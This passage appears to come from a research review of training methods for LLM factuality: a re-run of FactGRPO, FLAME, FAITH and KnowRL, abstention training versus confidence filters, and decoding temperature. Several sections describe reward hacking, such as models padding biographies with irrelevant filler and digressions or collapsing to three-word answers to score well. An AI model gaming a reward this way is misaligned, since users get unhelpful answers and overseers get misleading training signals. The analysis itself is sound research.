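No method significantly improved short answers. FactGRPO has the highest accuracy on SimpleQA, but it gives 38 percentage points more wrong answers than the original model and only 1.8 points more correct ones. It still ranks first on the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct, with 6.6 compared with the original model's 5.7. This score is meant to balance accuracy against caution, but it creates the same incentive to guess described earlier.

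The next table shows the results for long answers, with K set to 20 for biographies and 19 for instructions. "Filtered" scores give no credit for claims that a language model judges irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Biographies: claims | Supported | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@K | Instructions: filtered F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
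| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Only two improvements over the original model are statistically significant. One is FAITH's gain in filtered precision on biographies, which comes from one-line answers that average 0.4 supported claims each. The other is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in filtered F1@20, which is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20. On the instructions, FactGRPO scores slightly below the original model once irrelevant claims get no credit.

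Even that small gain probably doesn't come from the three-part reward. The FactGRPO model's unfiltered F1@20 on biographies was 0.394 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.383 after reinforcement learning. Across all the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested at both stages, the last stage of training changed precision and F1@K by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant.

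### What the models did with the rewards

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favoured length, format or brevity over factuality and that the models exploited this. The evidence for these weaknesses is good, but it is less clear that training on the rewards caused the models' behaviour.

Their examples for FactGRPO resemble the answer about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple. The Suarez answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. Since the relevance term adds at most 0.1, a relevant answer would need more than 0.83 for precision to earn a higher reward. For a little-known person, the reward therefore favours padding over a plain admission of ignorance, because an answer without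 claims scores 0 for precision and at most 0.1 in total.

These examples come from a first run, where Amatya and colleagues accidentally left out the relevance term. A second run with the term produced much the same results. In both runs, biographies with more filler claims had higher average rewards.

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range across methods that write full answers. When irrelevant claims were removed, FactGRPO lost 11% of its supported claims on biographies, compared with 12% for the original model. On the instructions, it lost 25%, compared with 20% for the original model. Filler clearly raises the reward, but in this short training run the model added little or none to its biographies and perhaps some to its other answers.

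KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the original model's but fewer supported ones, and precision fell from 35.1% to 28.1%. The reward didn't cause this drop, since precision was already down to 27.0% after the initial supervised training, before the model had received any reward. The reward also failed to correct the long, imprecise answers. It was designed for short questions and hardly works for biographies, because the model did not produce the expected format and the fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which these prompts do not supply.

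FAITH's collapse also began before reinforcement learning. Its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3 after supervised training on short reference answers, and stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. The reward didn't reverse this because it accepts any reply contained in the reference answer. The collapse mainly shows that the method doesn't carry over to long answers, since Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers and test only those. Amatya and colleagues argue that testing FAITH on biographies is nonetheless fair because Dong and colleagues present it as a general method for improving factuality.

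Another comparison supports the criticism of the rewards more directly. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the original model's answers higher than those of the FLAME-trained model. FactGRPO's reward scored the FactGRPO-trained model's answers highest, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check. Rewards that measure factuality well should at least produce similar rankings, but the rankings from these rewards often differed.

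Besides adding filler, a model that writes from supplied documents can satisfy an automatic checker by copying them, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes. That paper also proposes a simple test for trivially true sentences, which gives no credit to any sentence that the question alone is enough to support. This would catch an answer that rephrases the question, but probably not an accurate digression about garden designers.

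### How much the scores depend on the measurement

The re-run used the same kind of automatic scoring as the original studies, so Amatya and colleagues tested how much the scores change when the answers stay the same.

For all models that answered at length, relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the instructions. Scores also depended on K, which is usually the median number of claims across the tested models, so adding or removing a model can change every model's score. K for biographies ranged from 5 to 29 across the groups of models scored, and the original model's F1@K fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as K rose. The ranking changed much less, and FactGRPO came first at every value of K.

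The source of evidence mattered most. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the original model's precision dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models with long answers also lost about twenty points. Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. With Wikipedia as the source, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to above it, and FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. The finding that no method clearly beats the original model therefore depends partly on which source is used to check the claims.

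Other steps add noise. When the same system extracted claims from the same answers twice, the two lists were identical for fewer than half of the answers. The system also counted some near-duplicates as separate claims, and bare song titles as supported facts. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the TruthfulQA judge changed up to a third of the grades, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

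Two authors also checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it labeled supported, but only 65% of those it labeled unsupported.

Errors of this size can change a score considerably. In the original model's biographies, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of the 27.6 claims per answer, or 43%. If the audit's error rates applied to all the claims, about 17 would be supported, or 62%. This is only a rough illustration, because the audit deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones.

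The relevance filter made the same kind of mistake. Among the claims the two annotators agreed on, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. Ignoring filler therefore probably lowers precision by less than the measured 4 to 15 points.

### Whether an answer contains the facts that matter

All of these scores start from the claims in the answer, so they can't show which important facts are missing. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, start from outside sources instead. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of facts from them and has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If both ratings count equally, the weight of a fact is

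(relevance − 1) / 4 + (salience − 1) / 4

Importance-aware recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all facts on the list.

Suppose a list about Ada Lovelace has three facts: she published notes on the Analytical Engine (rated 5 and 5), she died at 36 (3 and 3), and she had three children (3 and 2). Their weights are 2, 1 and 0.75. An answer that mentions only the notes covers one of the three facts but has an importance-aware recall of 53%. An answer that gives only her age at death and the number of children covers two of the three but has a recall of 47%. F1@K would be higher for the second answer, because it makes more supported claims.

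Filler can't raise this kind of recall unless it matches a fact on the list. But the measure replaces only the recall part of F1@K, so filler can still raise precision.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them from 2024, and found that they covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full set of relevant ones. Writing more didn't always help. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list of relevant facts and covered 44.4% of them, with a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini covered almost as many, 42.6%, with only 5.2 claims per fact and a precision of 38.6%. These coverage figures count all facts equally.

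Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This holds for biographies and varied writing tasks, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

The new measure also depends heavily on the evidence, since a fact that the retrieved documents omit can't be on the list. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 8.0% on biographies, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 25.9% for the same model and Amatya and colleagues 35.1%. The studies covered partly different sets of people, but a gap this large probably comes more from the evidence and the checker.

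### What the re-run leaves open

The re-run is strong evidence that the published gains are hard to obtain with modest resources, but much weaker evidence that the methods don't work. In the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues used one 8B model and trained it once per method, updating only a small set of added weights. A single run per method doesn't show how much the results would vary by chance.

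The limits matter most for FactGRPO. Chen and colleagues updated the whole model and used 40 high-end processors, while the re-run used two or three. Over the re-run's 400 steps, the average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first fifth of training to 0.718 in the last, so the re-run can't show how answers change when the reward rises more.

But the short reinforcement learning run doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their results already differed after supervised fine-tuning, which came first. In the original study, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released examples for this stage, but precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. This earlier difference may come from updating only added weights, from the different checking system or from the different set of people.

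FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the common comparison. It is meant to train a model on its own answers, but Amatya and colleagues reused the answers from their 70B re-run, so Llama-3.1-8B learned from text written by a larger and older model. This may be why FLAME's advantage over ordinary training doesn't appear there, although the comparison also leaves out ordinary DPO.

Other teams have had more success with rewards based on VeriScore. In *Only Say What You Know*, such a reward improved Llama-3.1-8B on all five benchmarks, by 4 to 10 points of F1@K. On Factory, one of the five, all three Qwen3 models got worse. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the share of unsupported claims from Qwen3-4B by 29% with their version of the reward, whereas in *Only Say What You Know* the same model's F1@K fell slightly. Both results can be true if the model became more precise while giving fewer correct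 facts, though the two teams also used different training and test questions.

These results make it unlikely that the published gain in precision was a fluke. They are weaker evidence that one reward can improve all three qualities, because F1@K does not measure relevance, and the version that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained gave worse answers to general requests.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time the study came out, only the FAITH team had replied. It supplied the missing data for the correction step and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

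### What would settle the matter

The most useful next step would be to repeat FactGRPO at full length on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, updating the whole model with the published settings. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary. Saving the model after supervised fine-tuning would separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward. A second set of runs without the relevance term would show what that term adds. If the original result is sound, precision on biographies should rise by about twenty points in most runs, without a loss of supported claims.

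People would need to judge at least some of the answers. Chen and colleagues used no human checks because of the cost, and Amatya and colleagues audited single claims. Readers who don't know which model wrote an answer could judge whether it addresses the question. Others could check a sample of claims, including some that the automatic checker rejected. Checking claims against both web search and a fixed reference source would show whether a gain depends on the source of evidence, and measuring importance-aware recall would show whether the trained model still gives the central facts.

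A test of the short-answer methods KnowRL and FAITH should also use training questions that the starting model sometimes answers correctly. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts, but the model gets too little reward to learn from if it starts with almost no correct answers, as on SimpleQA. The test should report correct answers, errors and refusals separately.

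## Whether training teaches a model when to abstain

A model trained with KnowRL refused twice as many SimpleQA questions as before, but the results could not show whether it refused the right ones. There are two ways to get a model to withhold answers to short questions. Abstention training trains the model itself to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". In selective answering, the model answers every question, and a separate confidence estimator decides which answers the user sees. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in October 2026 and concluded that abstention training helps mostly by improving the model's answers rather than its choice of which ones to withhold.

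### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, uses supervised fine-tuning. The original model first answers the training questions. Each training example then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. An output of "I am unsure" from the trained model counts as an abstention. The labels record whether the model answered correctly before training, so they can become outdated as training changes the model.

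*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1. The training method, GRPO, compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same question. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when the group contains more errors than correct answers, and less likely when it contains fewer. For example, two errors and two abstentions average −0.5, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely.

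The table shows averages over four benchmarks that the models answered from memory. Risk is again the share of given answers that were wrong. In this version of R-Tuning, the model learned to say "I don't know" to questions that it had answered incorrectly in all 256 attempts.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
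| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

R-Tuning made Llama abstain much more often, but it removed correct and wrong answers in about the same proportion, so the risk hardly changed. TruthRL had almost the same coverage but a much lower risk, and lost only about one percentage point of correct answers. The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention in both models.

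Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, make the penalty adjustable. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, and trains a separate model for each value of L. They first tested it on logic puzzles where some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Trained with no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Trained with a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but 10% of the easy ones.

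The trade-off was less favourable on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. This meant losing three correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if an error loses ten points but not if it loses one. A penalty of 1 worked better for ordinary use, with 87.6% correct and 6.25% wrong.

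### Estimating confidence from outside

Selective answering needs a score for each answer. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but it depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. Another, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Zhang and colleagues sample ten extra answers and group those that mean the same thing. If a group contains a share p of the answers, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean "Paris", 0.50 if eight mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", and 1.61 if five different answers appear twice each. The system withholds answers to questions with high entropy. This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

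A trained probe uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct. To build one, Zhang and colleagues record that activity at the end of each answer to a set of training questions, label each answer correct or incorrect, and fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the labelled data. A probe needs labelled answers in advance, but adds almost no computation when the model is in use.

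### Comparing risk at equal coverage

Comparing these approaches with a single score can mislead, because the ranking depends on how heavily the score penalizes errors. Of the two imaginary models in the discussion of coverage, the cautious one answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Wei, Yang and colleagues rank models by the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which gives the cautious model 4.9 points and the other 64. If the score subtracted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, the cautious model would win by 4.5 to 0.

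Zhang and colleagues therefore set the filter's threshold so that it shows as many answers as the trained model gives, and then compare risk. They also derive the equation for risk that appeared earlier, by counting errors. Suppose the original model gets W of N questions wrong. Training corrects a net K of these errors, and abstention withholds B answers that the original model would have got wrong. The number of errors left is

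W − K − B

At coverage c, the model answers c × N questions, so the risk is

W / (cN) − K / (cN) − B / (cN)

W / N is r₀, so the first term is r₀ / c. The second term is answering ability, G_ans. B is the number of withheld questions, (1 − c) × N, times distinguishing ability, G_dis, so the last term is ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis. Two methods with the same starting model and equal coverage can differ in risk only through G_ans and G_dis.

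Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The table shows averages over the nine combinations.

| Method | Withheld questions the original model got wrong (G_dis) | Gain from better answers (G_ans) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, filtered by token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Original model, filtered by P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
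| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

How much TruthRL appears to improve abstention depends heavily on the estimator it is compared with. TruthRL seems much better than token probability at identifying when to abstain, but semantic entropy does just as well without any training. TruthRL's remaining advantage comes from better answers.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, at a coverage of 72.7%, TruthRL had a risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for the original model filtered by semantic entropy. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points, and slightly worse choices about what to withhold raised it by 0.2 points. The original model would have got about 40% of all the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would give a G_dis of about 40%. Withholding them by token probability gave a G_dis of only 44%.

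G_dis scores every abstention by what the original model would have answered. If TruthRL abstains on a question that it could now answer correctly but the original model could not, the abstention still counts as good. The split therefore can't show how many correct answers the trained model withholds.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, training for accuracy and then applying a filter might work as well. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained each model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then used semantic entropy or a probe as the filter. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on the same questions with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

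Each row of the table compares average risk at the coverage of the abstention-trained models in that row.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0.5 points for abstaining | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, 0 points for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
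| TruthRL, −0.5 points for abstaining | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO do worse than the untrained model with a filter. TAPS with a probe has a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL and does better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

That lead comes entirely from one model. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering, TAPS won all nine comparisons and its average risk was 5 points lower than TruthRL's. With the other two models, it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The results are good evidence that a filter can match TruthRL, but weaker evidence that it is generally better.

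Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons against the original model with the same filter. It sometimes made the model's own confidence less informative, especially for Llama. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

### Why the answer rate is hard to adjust

A filter can also produce any level of coverage, because its threshold determines how many answers it shows. The natural way to adjust TruthRL's coverage is to change the reward for abstaining and train again. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model that followed the incentive would answer when its confidence was above 25%, 50% and 75%. In practice, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions with the highest reward for abstaining (45.5%) than with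 the lowest (38.2%), the opposite of the intended effect.

In another test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coverage was close to 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. Coverage dropped sharply when the reward for abstaining was raised to −0.9, and raising it further made little difference.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for this kind of behaviour. One is that GRPO rescales rewards by subtracting the group's average and then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four of five replies are abstentions that score 0 and one is an answer. A correct answer that earns 1 is rescaled to 2, and a wrong answer that loses 9 is rescaled to −2. When answers are rare, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

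The same arithmetic could explain the sudden drop in TruthRL's coverage. In a group with only errors and abstentions, the rescaled scores are the same whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0. The pressure to abstain vanishes only at −1, where an abstention earns the same as an error. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with a version of GRPO without this division, and their models' caution depended on the penalty. They also used different tasks and a wider range of penalties, so the comparison doesn't prove that rescaling is the cause.

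The other explanation is that a model can almost stop answering and then get stuck. Suppose half of the questions are easy for a model, which gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, which it gets right 20% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if training changes a general tendency to answer that affects both kinds, the hard questions lower that tendency much more strongly than the easy ones raise it.

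If p is the probability of answering, the gradient from the reward is proportional to p × (1 − p). The gradient from the KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour, contains the same factor. Once p is close to zero, both gradients are small and do little to make the model answer again. As p falls, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

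Che and colleagues tested whether training teaches Qwen2.5-1.5B when to abstain, using 500 questions that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The median stayed at 1.000 when the hard training questions no longer contributed to the reward, so those questions caused the drop. A 7B model's probability of answering fell as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

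These experiments used a mixture of questions chosen to meet the conditions for collapse, and the model's first token had to be a choice to answer or refuse. Che and colleagues don't expect every TruthRL run to collapse, because its penalty is only 1 and its training questions may not meet the conditions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TruthRL models still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. In the Reinforced Hesitation experiments, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% early in training with a penalty of 10, then fell back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model collapsed and ended up abstaining on everything.

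Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, with one reward for being correct and another for accurate confidence. Once the model is in use, the system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Rewarding accurate confidence alone would be a mistake, because a model that is right 30% of the time could raise its score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

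### What models do when the prompt states the penalty

It would be simpler if one model could adjust its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical exam questions and difficult science questions. The prompt allowed the models to abstain and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. With so many errors, most of the models would have scored higher at that penalty by never answering.

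In the open-rubric experiment, the four newer models usually abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override what training has taught is therefore too strong as a general claim. But training with a stated penalty also had only a small effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with varying penalties in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

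Models can estimate their confidence poorly, and they can also fail to use a probability they are given when deciding whether to answer. Moon showed small open models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer under a stated threshold. If the probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

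In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten open models decide whether to answer, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as questions about unsolved problems. They did not test stated penalties. They compared each model's strongest preference for a word that begins an answer with its strongest preference for one that begins an abstention, measured just before the model wrote its first word. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

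A small share of each model's components, typically about 5%, had most of the influence on whether it answered or abstained. Those that push the model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the activity of these components chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. So a model can contain better information about whether to answer than its behaviour suggests, which is also why probes can work. However, recognising that a question has no answer is different from recognising that one's own answer is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues studied only the first.

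### Whether either approach works on new questions

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. In practice, users' questions differ from those used to set up the system. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a second copy of the model as a selector to judge whether candidate answers to TriviaQA questions were correct. They compared the selector with a filter based on P(True) and with four versions of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering or abstaining correctly.

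The required confidence was 65% or 85%, and the table gives averages over both. The reinforcement learning row shows the version that did best on TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

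On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% level, where the filter had shown answers to only two of 2,000 questions. The differences between the versions of reinforcement learning varied too much from run to run to show which was best.

On NQ-Open, a dataset that none of the methods had trained on, every method scored below a model that always abstains. At the 85% level, 34% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, although the intended limit was 15%. The selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than P(True) did, but its confidence scores no longer matched how often answers were right. Automatic grading exaggerated the problem by rejecting some correct answers. After a person checked some of the grading, the selector's score on NQ-Open was close to zero, which is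 not clearly better than always abstaining.

Terven and colleagues also found that raising the required confidence from 65% to 85% lowered the reinforcement-trained model's coverage on TriviaQA by only two points. One possible reason is that when all sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so how the replies compare with each other doesn't change. The model learns from the threshold only when some replies are abstentions.

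Moon found a similar weakness in filters. A P(True) threshold tuned on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at the 75% level did worse than simply offering the model "I abstain" as a possible reply. But transfer doesn't always fail. Reinforced Hesitation kept its trade-off between errors and abstentions when Mohamadi and colleagues trained on one set of medical questions and tested on another.

### The case for training abstention in

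A model that has learned to abstain needs no extra step when someone uses it. Semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers to each question and checking which ones mean the same thing. A probe takes much less computation, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. It also needs labelled answers and may need refitting whenever the model changes.

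Training can also produce better decisions about when to abstain than a weak confidence estimate does. On mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence, withholding that model's answers when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues did not compare Reinforced Hesitation with the stronger probes and selectors in the later studies.

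A system can also use trained abstentions to route questions between models. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the model abstained. This produced 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty produced 91.1%, with about ten times as many attempts.

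The two approaches can work together. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage. But a filter can't recover an answer when the model has already abstained, so the combination can't reach higher coverage than the trained model alone.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A fair test would start from the same models, including larger ones, and give both approaches the same training questions and the same amount of computation. The abstention models would be trained with a wide range of penalties, with and without GRPO's rescaling, to show whether the narrow range of answer rates comes from abstention training itself or from one common way of doing it. Each setting would need several runs, because Terven and colleagues' changes to reinforcement learning sometimes had opposite effects in different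 runs.

The comparison would also need questions from datasets that neither side had used for training or for setting thresholds. For each method, researchers should report risk at several levels of coverage, how closely the error rate matched the chosen limit, and the cost per question. To measure judgement separately from knowledge, they could force the abstention-trained model to answer the questions it had declined. If most of those answers were wrong, and the model had withheld fewer correct answers than a good filter did at the same coverage, it would have learned something about when to abstain that a filter could not provide.

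## How much temperature and other decoding choices matter

A trained model supplies probabilities for the next token, and a decoding procedure uses them to build the answer. Anyone who runs the model can change this procedure without retraining the model. In recent tests, setting the temperature to zero, which is often recommended when answers have to be factual, made little difference to factuality for most current models at ordinary settings.

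### What temperature does to an answer

A model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, called a logit. At temperature T, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

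Suppose someone asks for a painter's birth year, and the model considers three years, each written as a single token.

| Temperature | 1921 | 1923 | 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100% if 1921 is right, but cuts it from 30% to 0% if 1923 is right, in which case the model makes the same mistake every time. Over many questions like this one, a calibrated model would get 38% right (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) at a temperature of 1 and 50% right at 0, so even then half of its answers would be wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) likewise notes that in industrial uses, a low temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot fix missing, outdated or wrong knowledge.

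The gain shrinks when one answer has nearly all the probability. If the most likely year has a probability of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, accuracy rises only from 96% to 98%. The gain disappears when all the answers are equally likely. This may happen with the 365 possible dates for a birthday that wasn't in the training data, and always choosing the same date is then no more accurate than choosing at random.

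Temperature can also change how often a model abstains. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.4 and six dates have 0.1 each. The model abstains 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and always abstains at zero. If a single date instead has the remaining 0.6, the model never abstains at zero. A lower temperature can therefore make false statements more or less common.

On short questions, a low temperature mostly reduces the variety of answers rather than their informativeness. Methods that estimate confidence by comparing several sampled answers need some of that variety, because they rely on the answers being able to differ.

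### Tests on recalled facts

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found that accuracy fell steadily for all five models and all three question sets as they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. In some cases, small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

However, Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had already answered correctly at a temperature of zero, 1,000 for each model and dataset. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall. In the birth-year example, if 1921 is right, accuracy likewise falls from 100% at zero to 66% at 0.5, 50% at 1 and 42% at 2. They left out the questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Accuracy on those starts at zero and can only rise, reaching about 26% at a temperature of 1 in the example. Their selection suits their aim of measuring how stable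 a model's correct answers are, but it doesn't show how temperature affects accuracy on a normal mix of questions.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four models at two temperatures and kept everything else the same. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. Recall is complete if the answer gives every verified version and nothing false, and fails if the answer gives no verified version or includes a wrong one.

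| Model | Complete recall, T = 1 | Complete recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

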